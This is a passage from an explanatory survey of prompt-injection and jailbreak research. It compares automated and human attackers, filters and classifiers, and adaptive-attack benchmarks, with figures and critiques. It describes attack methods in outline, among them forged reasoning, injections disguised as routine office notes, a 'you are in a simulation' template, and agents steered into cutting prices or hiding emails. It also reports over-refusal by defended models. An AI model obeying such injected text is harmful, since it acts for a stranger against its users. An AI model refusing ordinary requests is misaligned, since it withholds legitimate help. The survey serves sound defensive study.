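5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The attacker earns a reward if a valid injection achieves the harmful goal, and nothing if the injection is invalid. The defender earns a reward if it resists the attack and completes the original task, so it gains nothing by refusing everything.

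When the researchers used only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Using a varied group forced it to look for each defender's weaknesses. During training, GPT-Red also discovered on its own the forged-reasoning attack that Ye and colleagues had studied.

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run. They also tested GPT-Red on an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, offer a new item worth over $100 for the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

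OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The researchers trained on the weaker half of one set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back whole datasets and all of the agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. It also resisted 95.9% of a difficult set of direct injections with forged reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

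Indirect injections remain harder to stop than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks but 3.77% of attempts in OpenAI's indirect tests.

These results are good evidence that GPT-5.6 resists the kinds of attacks GPT-Red tends to find, but weaker evidence about attacks from other sources. OpenAI built the attacker, the defender and most of the tests, and GPT-5.6 may have learned to recognise patterns in GPT-Red's attacks. After the researchers corrected a grading error, the scores showed that GPT-5.6 had resisted every attack in an outside collection of injections written by people. Other changes to the model may explain part of the improvement since GPT-5.1.

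Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on image-based attacks, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks that seek content OpenAI prohibits. For indirect injections, the rules also limit the attacker to one tool result or a set of ordinary files. This excludes attacks that plant mutually reinforcing text on several web pages, which the Meta-SecAlign researchers did not test either.

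### Instructions that the user wants followed

Training can also make a model treat harmless input as hostile. A model trained with the 2024 version of the instruction hierarchy did worse than the comparison model on two kinds of harmless input: basic questions about the system message, and permitted requests worded like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues designed these tests to provoke mistakes, and expected little effect on ordinary use.

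Chen and colleagues show that developers using Meta-SecAlign can choose how strongly the model resists attacks by blending the weights of the defended and undefended models, without further training. Moving the blend towards the defended model lowered the average attack success rate considerably and average usefulness only slightly.

No setting of this kind solves the problem of legitimate instructions inside documents. In one AgentDojo task, the user tells the agent to read a file of notices from her landlord and adjust her rent payment accordingly. If a notice contains an instruction to pay a new amount from next month, the agent has to follow it. The 2024 hierarchy treated every instruction in a tool result as conflicting, even though the same paper gives a web page's "click here" as an example of an aligned instruction.

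Meta-SecAlign shows that a model can learn to work with commands without obeying them. Chen and colleagues asked it to make 804 imperative sentences clearer, and it rewrote 78.9% correctly, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model. The rent task requires a different skill, because the agent must follow some of what it reads. The method assumes that the trusted parts of the input have already been identified, and its developers exclude cases where the agent has to identify them itself.

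In the rent task, the user has authorized the model to take the payment amount from the landlord's notice, but not to follow a request in the notice for copies of her bank statements. To teach this distinction, developers would need training examples in which the user's request determines how far the model should follow a document.

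## Checking inputs and outputs with filters

Training examples cannot cover every string an attacker might write, so many developers also add separate programs called filters. An input filter checks text before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the reply before it reaches the user. The defense trilemma does not apply to a filter that can refuse text, but the filter still has to distinguish an attack from an ordinary request.

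### Perplexity

The simplest input filters look for gibberish. They use perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of *m* tokens,

log PPL = −(1/*m*) [log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂) + … + log *p*(*x*ₘ)]

where each *p* is the probability the model gives to that token after the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. If every token has a probability of 0.0001, it is 10,000. The filter rejects any text above a chosen threshold.

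A GCG search picks tokens for their effect on the reply, not for fluency, so its suffixes usually have very high perplexity. A filter that averages over the whole message can still miss a short suffix in a long message. Eighty ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 10, followed by a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000, have an overall perplexity of only about 40. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring each short stretch of text separately.

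Neither version works against fluent text such as the kazoo note on the library's noticeboard, which is about as predictable as any other notice. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) points out that some automated searches also produce natural-looking text that passes perplexity filters.

### Early tests of filtering and rewriting

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested several simple defences against GCG suffixes on open models with about 7 billion parameters, including a filter that rejects prompts with high perplexity. They set the threshold just high enough to pass every harmful request without a suffix, so only the suffix could trigger the filter. On Vicuna-7B, suffixes succeeded on 79% of requests without a defence, but none passed the filter.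 When the researchers changed the search for suffixes to favour low perplexity as well, it rarely found any that both worked and passed a version of the filter that checks the prompt in segments.

The basic filter also flagged an average of 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed version flagged 9%. The windowed rate ranged from 2% to 16%, depending on which model calculated the perplexity. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high for a filter that simply rejects text, and suggested passing suspicious messages to other defences instead.

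Paraphrasing is one such defence. GPT-3.5 reworded each request before the target model received it, which usually removed the suffix. The attack success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests without a suffix. But paraphrasing can't make a model refuse requests it never learned to refuse. Alpaca-7B complied with 95% of harmful requests without a suffix, and still complied with 88% after paraphrasing. The quality of answers to ordinary instructions fell by about 10–15%, perhaps partly because GPT-3.5 sometimes answered an instruction instead of rewording it. An accurate paraphrase would also preserve the command in the kazoo note, because it changes the wording but not the meaning.

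Retokenisation splits some tokens into smaller ones without changing the text, so "studying" might become "study" and "ing". This breaks up the token combinations that the search found. It cut the attack's success rate to 52% on both Vicuna and another model, Guanaco. But Vicuna also complied with 11% of harmful requests that had no suffix, up from 6%, so its refusals may have depended partly on the usual tokens.

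In 2023, Jain and colleagues stressed that these defences did well partly because searches over text were slow and weak. They warned that the defences could do worse against better searches.

### Random changes and a majority vote

Optimised suffixes are fragile. Robey, Wong and colleagues (*SmoothLLM*, 2023) found that randomly changing 10% of a GCG suffix's characters could cut its success rate to below 1%. Their defence makes several copies of a message, changes random characters in each and runs the model on all of them. An automatic judge labels each reply as a jailbreak or not, and the defence returns one of the replies with the majority label. With more than six copies, the success rate fell from 98% on Vicuna and about 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both.

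Suppose the changes defeat the attack in each copy with probability *q*. With *N* copies, and ties counting as safe, the defence works with probability

Σ C(*N*, *t*) *q*ᵗ (1 − *q*)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

where the sum runs over every *t* from *N*/2, rounded up, to *N*, and C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With ten copies and *q* = 0.8, the result is 99.4%. That leaves a 0.6% chance per attempt, so an attacker who submits the same message 100 times, with fresh random changes each time, has about a 47% chance of succeeding at least once.

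Robey and colleagues turn this formula into a certificate by calculating *q* for a given suffix, assuming that the suffix fails whenever at least *u* of its characters change. The certificate therefore doesn't cover suffixes that can still work after *u* or more characters change.

Random character changes are less effective against fluent attacks, because a sentence with a few misspelt words keeps its meaning. Against an automated attack that rewords requests in plain English, the defence only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. The changes can also damage ordinary messages. Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3% when the defence made 20 copies of each message and changed 5% of the characters in each copy. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*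 (2024) therefore proposes random changes that preserve a message's meaning.

Running the model on ten copies of each message takes about ten times as much computation. Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker still does most of the computation, since a standard GCG search takes about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix. But the defender must process the extra copies for every message from every user, while a suffix from a single search may work on many requests.

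### Erase-and-check: a proof relative to the checker

Kumar and colleagues developed a defence with a stronger certificate. It uses a checker, which is any program that labels text as harmful or safe. The defence runs the checker on the full message, then erases tokens one at a time from the end, checking again after each, until it has erased a set number. It rejects the message if the checker labels any version harmful. The table shows an invented example with a three-word suffix, treating each word as one token.

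| Tokens erased | Text given to the checker | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Break into my neighbour's house lamp river apple | Safe |
| 1 | Break into my neighbour's house lamp river | Safe |
| 2 | Break into my neighbour's house lamp | Safe |
| 3 | Break into my neighbour's house | **Harmful** |

The software covers suffixes of up to 20 tokens by checking 21 versions of the message, with 0 to 20 tokens erased from the end. Suppose the checker flags a request *P* on its own, and an attacker appends a suffix of *j* tokens, where *j* is at most 20. The version with *j* tokens erased is *P*, so the checker flags it and the software rejects the message. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and the 21 checks cover all of them.

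This proves unreachability. When the imposed state is *P* and the control input is a suffix with *k* ≤ 20, no such suffix can get the message accepted. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker searches or what they know.

The certificate depends on the checker flagging *P*. When Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2 as the checker, it flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model they fine-tuned for the job, flagged all 120 in its test set. These are also the certified detection rates, because the certificate covers exactly the requests that the checker flags without a suffix. It does not cover a 21-token suffix, or a user who rewords the request until the checker misses it.

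More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If the checker wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 21 checks is 1 − 0.99²¹, or about 19%. A shortened prompt can also look more harmful than the original. "How do I kill a Python process?" is a routine programming question, but without its last two words it becomes "How do I kill a". In practice, errors on such similar texts are far from independent, and the measured false-alarm rates were much lower. With up to 20 tokens erased, the software accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 as the checker and 98% with DistilBERT, which the researchers had also trained on shortened versions of safe prompts.

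The method requires much more computation when the attacker can write anywhere in the message. A 100-token message needs about 1,800 checks if he can insert one block of up to 20 tokens at any position, and more than 10²⁰ if he can scatter 20 tokens throughout it. Even with the fast DistilBERT checker, guarding against six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt.

### Classifiers trained on written rules

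A better checker would improve any of these defences. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained classifiers to detect requests and replies about weapons of mass destruction. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and restricted kinds, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model wrote examples of each kind, and the researchers varied them through translation, rewording and known jailbreak techniques. They then fine-tuned one classifier on inputs and another on outputs.

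After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the software stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore see an answer as it appears, without waiting for a check at the end.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody submitted a method that drew out answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. One submission initially seemed to succeed, but a software error had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged the reply.

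The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make a product useless. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute, and it blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. But this version covered only chemical weapons, and the paid attackers had never tested it. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of topics, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of traffic. No system in the study had both the thousands of hours of testing and the low refusal rate.

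In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates each reply together with the conversation before it. To reduce compute, they used two stages. The first classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second, which needs more compute. If the first uses a third as much compute as the second and passes on 10% of exchanges, the average compute is 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of what running the second on every exchange would take.

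The final version uses a probe for the first stage. The probe predicts from activations that the guarded model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would take about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion. The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

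| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. The system clearly saves computation, but the evidence that it is more robust than the other systems is less certain. At the rate seen with the first system, testers would have found about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the test questions and rewards changed between rounds.

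Expert testers working outside the reward programme have beaten such classifiers, including the two-stage system, though it took them substantial effort and automated tools.

The classifiers can keep refusal rates low partly because they cover a narrow subject that few users ask about. Prompt injections aren't limited to such a subject, as the forwarded sales figures show. Detectors built for injections also have to withstand attackers who adapt to them.

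### Barrier functions during decoding

An output classifier can stop a reply but can't improve it. Some researchers have therefore borrowed control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep a moving system within safe limits. Let *h* be the safety margin, such as a toxicity threshold minus the reply's current toxicity score. The margin is negative when the text is too toxic. In its simplest form, the barrier condition is

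d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*ch*

for some positive constant *c*. With *c* = 1, the margin may shrink at a rate of up to 0.8 when it is 0.8, but only 0.1 when it is 0.1. Because the permitted rate falls along with the margin, a margin that starts above zero never drops below it.

The filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies this condition. If **u** is the correction and **v** describes how it affects the margin, the requirement often takes the form **v** · **u** ≥ *b*. When *b* is zero or negative, the reply is already safe enough and the filter does nothing. Otherwise the smallest correction is

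**u** = (*b* / |**v**|²) **v**

For **v** = (3, 4) and *b* = 10, this gives (1.2, 1.6), and 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 is exactly 10.

Researchers have applied such corrections at different points. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes one filter that removes undesirable words as the model generates text, and another that adds a single token at the start of the input and adjusts that token's vector. *BarrierSteer* (2026) corrects the model's internal activations, using a learned safety classifier to define the margin.

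A reply that satisfies the basic condition may still come arbitrarily close to the threshold, where a small error would push it over. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, therefore require a minimum margin ε. They use a penalty

*V*(*h*) = log[*h* / (*h* − ε)]

which grows without limit as *h* falls towards ε. With ε = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.22 at a margin of 0.5 and 2.4 at a margin of 0.11. They prove that the margin stays above ε if it starts there and certain other conditions hold, including that the correction always has some effect on the score. The minimum margin also allows for an imperfect score. If the score is never off by more than 0.03, a measured margin of 0.1 leaves a true margin of at least 0.07.

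The proof applies to an idealised transformer whose layers form a continuous process, without causal masking or random choice of tokens. Singh and colleagues say that it guarantees nothing about a deployed model, and their experiments are simulations on a small transformer. Like erase-and-check, the method depends on its classifier. If the classifier gives harmful text a low toxicity score, the filter will maintain a large margin while the model writes that text.

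### Checking for a known secret

A filter needs no judgement if the developer knows exactly what text must not appear in the output. Suppose a system prompt contains a password of 20 random letters and digits. A few lines of code can search every reply for that string and block any match. There are about 7 × 10³⁵ possible passwords, so a harmless reply will practically never contain the right one by chance. As long as the code works, a reply containing the password is outside the reachable set for every input of any length. Harmful replies in general share no fixed string to search for, and whether a reply is harmful can depend on the context.

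Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, compared this kind of filter with eight other configurations. They gave a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro a system prompt containing three secrets and switched off the model's built-in safety filters. An attacking model sent ten messages per round and used the replies to revise its approach, for up to 500 rounds. Each leaked secret added 0.3 to a reply's score, and leaked instructions or the chatbot's name added smaller amounts. The table shows roughly how many attacks it took to reach a score of at least 0.9.

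| Defence | Attacks needed | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 1.0 |
| Screening the user's messages | 390 | At least 0.9 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 490 | At least 0.9 |
| Markers around the user's message | 840 | At least 0.9 |
| A stated order of priority | 2,470 | At least 0.9 |
| Security rules before and after the prompt | 2,770 | 0.95 |
| All of these plus the output filter | Not reached | 0 |
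| All of these without the output filter | Not reached in 5,000 | 0.1 |
| Output filter alone | Not reached | 0 |

Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the two configurations with an output filter, although they describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would total 30,000. They conclude that only output filtering withstood the attacks. However, the combined defences without an output filter scored at most 0.1, less than a single secret would add, so they leaked fragments of the instructions but no complete secret.

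The finding of zero leaks with output filtering is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter and the scoring program both looked for exact matches with the system prompt. The filter therefore blocked nearly everything that the scoring program could have counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both would miss a secret that the model reworded or encoded. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing, and the paper recommends its product.

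The results for the other defences don't have this weakness, because an exact match is clear proof of a leak. They also show that a short test can miss a leak. With security rules before and after the prompt, the worst score in the first 250 attacks was 0.05, but a nearly complete leak came about 2,500 attacks later.

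## Measuring resistance against attackers who adapt

A short test can miss a weakness, and so can a long one that repeats the same attacks. Researchers like fixed attacks because they are easy to run and make results easy to compare. But an attacker who fails can change the wording, so a defence that stops every attack on a published list may still fail against one that isn't on it.

### What a fixed set of attacks measures

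AgentDojo, the simulated workplace in which Hofer and colleagues ran their searches, comes with a fixed set of attacks. According to *Learning to Inject*, it has 97 user tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. Each task is paired with several attacker goals, giving 949 pairs. The software places an injection in something the agent will read, such as an email, then runs the agent and uses code to check whether the agent completed the user's task, the attacker's task or both. The injections follow six templates that people wrote in advance.

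A defence can score well on this test without adding any security. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AgentDojo's standard attack template succeeded in only 0.3% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have looked almost perfect. A filter may also block a template because of its wording, then miss the same command phrased differently.

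A model that resists every fixed attack may still be easy to steer with attacks that adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried the standard template on 80 AgentDojo pairs with GPT-5 Mini and no defence, and it never worked. When they let an automated search write and revise the injections, it succeeded on 75% of the same pairs.

Researchers working on image classifiers had already learned this. Ma and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which researchers broke thirteen defences, even though the developers of those defences had tested them against adaptive attacks.

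### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

The GPT-5 Mini result comes from the multi-company study that Willison described. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Each attack repeats a loop of proposing inputs, scoring the results, and using the promising inputs to propose new ones. They ran this loop with gradient methods, models trained by reinforcement learning, a search guided by a language model, and human attackers.

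The guided search works much like TAP. One language model writes injections, and a second grades the results from 1 to 10. Without these grades, the search would be guessing at random until its first success. It could query the agent up to 800 times for each pair.

Over 500 human attackers competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 AgentDojo challenges. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded to each attempt.

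Four of the twelve defences came with other benchmarks. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO, an optimised system prompt meant to stop jailbreaks, and in 100% against Circuit Breakers, a form of safety training. It also succeeded in every case the researchers tried against StruQ. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats failure as a sign of injection. The attacker evaded it every time and made the target model perform the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

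The researchers tested the other eight defences on AgentDojo. Meta-SecAlign is a trained model, so it has its own column in the table. Spotlighting marks which text is trusted, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are filters. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from the untrusted content. Each cell gives the standard template's success rate, then the search's.

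| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Meta-SecAlign (70B) | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 100% | 0% / 75% | 5% / 96% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% / 99% | 0% / 47% | 1% / 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% / 95% | 0% / 69% | 4% / 99% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% / 90% | 0% / 81% | 6% / 94% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% / 71% | 0% / 49% | 0% / 64% | 39% |
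| PromptGuard | 26% / 94% | 0% / 75% | 4% / 95% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% / 90% | 0% / 56% | 4% / 82% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% / 89% | 0% / 71% | 0% / 84% | 58% |

Nasr and colleagues say that their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. This is a fair summary of the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none of the reported success rates for GPT-5 Mini reaches 90%. They expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this. With no defence, the search needed a median of 13 queries for its first success on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 on GPT-5 Mini, counting only the pairs where it succeeded.

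PIGuard resisted the attacks best among the filters, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. The injections that passed the filters often read like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to stop them would block many harmless messages too.

People still did better than the search. At least one person succeeded on each of 29 combinations of model, defence and task that both attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them attempted each combination while the search ran once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

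The attackers' search also received the agent's output and, where there was a filter, the filter's confidence score. *Learning to Inject* argues that someone who plants an injection in a web page usually can't see what the agent writes. The results therefore show what a well-informed attacker can achieve, but they are much weaker evidence of how often an attacker without this feedback would succeed.

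### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

A model can also learn to write injections through reinforcement learning, but nearly all of its early attempts fail. An attempt earns a reward only if it gets the agent to make the intended tool call. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all zero, and the model can't learn from them which attempts were better.

RL-Hammer (Wen and colleagues, 2025) adds a weaker model to the training environment to provide more frequent feedback. It trains on one set of tasks and then attacks others. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that RL-Hammer successfully attacked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, but that attackers trained this way tend to produce similar injections. OpenAI's GPT-Red uses a varied group of defenders to address this problem.

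*Learning to Inject* presents AutoInject, which needs no weaker model in the target's environment. It keeps the best injection found so far, and a feedback model estimates the probability that each new one is more likely to succeed. The reward is

*R* = α · (attack succeeded) + β · (user's task completed) + γ · (comparison score)

where α, β and γ are weights. The attacker writes several injections at a time, and training favours those that did better than the rest of the group. It measures this with the advantage, which is the injection's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

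Suppose four injections all fail and the agent completes none of the user's tasks. Without the comparison score, all four rewards are zero and the attacker gets no training signal. If the comparison scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training then makes text like the last two injections more likely.

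The attacking model has only 1.5 billion parameters. The table compares it with the most successful AgentDojo template for each target.

| Target | Best template | AutoInject, up to 260 evaluations per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (144 banking cases) | 5.7% | 12.6% |

Part of AutoInject's lead must come from the number of attempts. The Claude figures also reflect an outside filter, because the researchers reached the model through a service that adds one. Against Meta-SecAlign, AutoInject succeeded in 21.9% of cases, while the guided search reached 96% with more queries and more feedback.

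Agents often completed more of their users' tasks when AutoInject attacked them. GPT-5-nano, for example, completed 80.4% of user tasks without an attack and 90.2% with one. This is partly because training rewards the attacker when the user's task succeeds. Training on a pair of user and attacker tasks also stops as soon as one attempt achieves both, so the higher figure probably comes from choosing the best of many attempts. Users whose tasks are completed have one less reason to look for a problem.

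### Adapting with very little feedback

The attacker in Ma and colleagues' test, also called AutoDojo, has much less information. It doesn't know which defence the agent has or what the user asked for, and learns only how many times each injection succeeded. Someone who redirects payments to his own account could get this count from the payments he receives. The same injection also has to work for several user requests, because an attacker who posts a hotel review can't rewrite it for each reader.

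A language model takes the most successful injections so far, suggests why they worked and writes a new one. It gets only six rounds for each goal. On GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, this raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% with the standard template to 28.0%. The rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4% against another filter, DataFilter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate against PIGuard rose only to 4.6%.

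A single number for PIGuard would therefore mean little. The rates in these two studies range from 0% to 71%, depending on the model, the attacker's knowledge and the number of attempts.

An attack's success also depends on how much the user's request leaves to outside content, and Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks on this basis. A request to change an address to one given in the message leaves nothing open. A request to pay the bill in a certain file leaves the amount and recipient open, and a request to do everything on an online to-do list leaves the action itself open. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user specified everything and 54.2% when the user left the action open. An injection in a to-do list can be just another item that looks nothing like an attack, which is the same difficulty the rent task raised for training.

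Defences that restrict the agent's actions mostly held up against AutoDojo. Nasr and colleagues left out those that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted content, because their attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen cases.

### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI, ran the largest of these tests with human attackers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The UK's AI Security Institute and several of the companies whose models were attacked sponsored the competition, which offered $40,000 in prizes. Participants saw the models under random names, so they couldn't choose targets by reputation.

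The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read, then leave it out of the summary.

The organisers wanted attacks that the user wouldn't notice. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked whether its final reply revealed the attack. Dziemian (2026) writes in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that an attack counted only if it passed both checks. That was true of 32 scenarios, but seven used only the action check and two used only the reply check.

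The paper gives these rates for five of the models:

| Model | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |

Of the 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of scientific knowledge, but Gemini fell to attacks almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

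They also took 2,679 successful attacks and tried each one on every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, while attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attackers might therefore do best to develop their attacks on the most resistant model available, although 44 attacks are a small sample. One template, based on the claim that the agent is inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

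The organisers call their rates an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Those conditions gave participants an advantage over most real attackers, but they don't establish a limit on what attackers can achieve. Successes grew steadily with the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. The top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a different group could have produced different rates.

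The organisers had the companies' filters switched off, and most models ran without private reasoning. The figures therefore apply to the models alone, not to the products people use.

### From one attempt to many

An attacker cares less about the success rate per attempt than about the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Developers increasingly publish both figures in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The table compares published figures for three models with the results of the earlier formula for repeated independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

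| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The formula overestimates the success rate every time because the test cases are not equally hard. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the cases and no chance in the other 37%. The average success rate for one attempt is then 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%. After ten attempts, attacks have succeeded in 54% of the vulnerable cases, which is 34% of all cases. After a hundred, they have succeeded in practically all the vulnerable cases, and the total levels off at 63%. This invented mixture almost exactly matches the figures for Claude Opus 4.5.

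Other mixtures would match them too. Attacks on the 37% might succeed once in 10,000 attempts instead of never, and a test with 100 attempts would hardly reveal the difference. Developers would still benefit from knowing whether there are a few weak cases or a small weakness everywhere, because they can find and fix weak cases one at a time.

The Gray Swan results show the same unevenness. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, 324 attempts would break a scenario about 80% of the time, and participants would have broken about 30 of the 37, but they broke 13. They did not spread their attempts evenly, which may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

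Each rate in the table depends on the attacks, the safeguards and the kind of agent, and a company may choose all three when it tests its own model, so the rates are not a ranking of the models.

### A swarm of attacking agents

By the autumn of 2026, the attacks from the Gray Swan competition had become a fixed set. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that less than 1% of these attacks succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers built a new test and a stronger attacker to find out whether these models were really that hard to steer.

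The test has 100 scenarios, which Gemini helped to write. In each, the agent has tools from two unrelated fields, and the user's task needs only one of them. For example, the user asks for a tutoring session, while the attacker wants the agent to record a certain blood pressure and heart rate in a health tracker. The attacker writes part of the last tool result. An attack succeeds only if, in its next turn, the agent calls the tool the attacker wants with almost exactly the details the attacker specified.

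Most of these calls would do no harm. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless ones because a model that would obey a stranger's instruction to do something ordinary may still refuse to steal a password, simply because it recognises theft. They add that harmless steps can combine into an attack such as ransomware, in which an agent lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals.

The attacker is a swarm of 16 agents in eight teams. Each agent can test up to 20 injections, for a maximum of 320 queries per scenario. The agents see a ranking of the best injections so far and leave notes for one another. Each team starts with a strategy from a collection the researchers had built by attacking an older Gemini model.

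The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt.

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
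| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |
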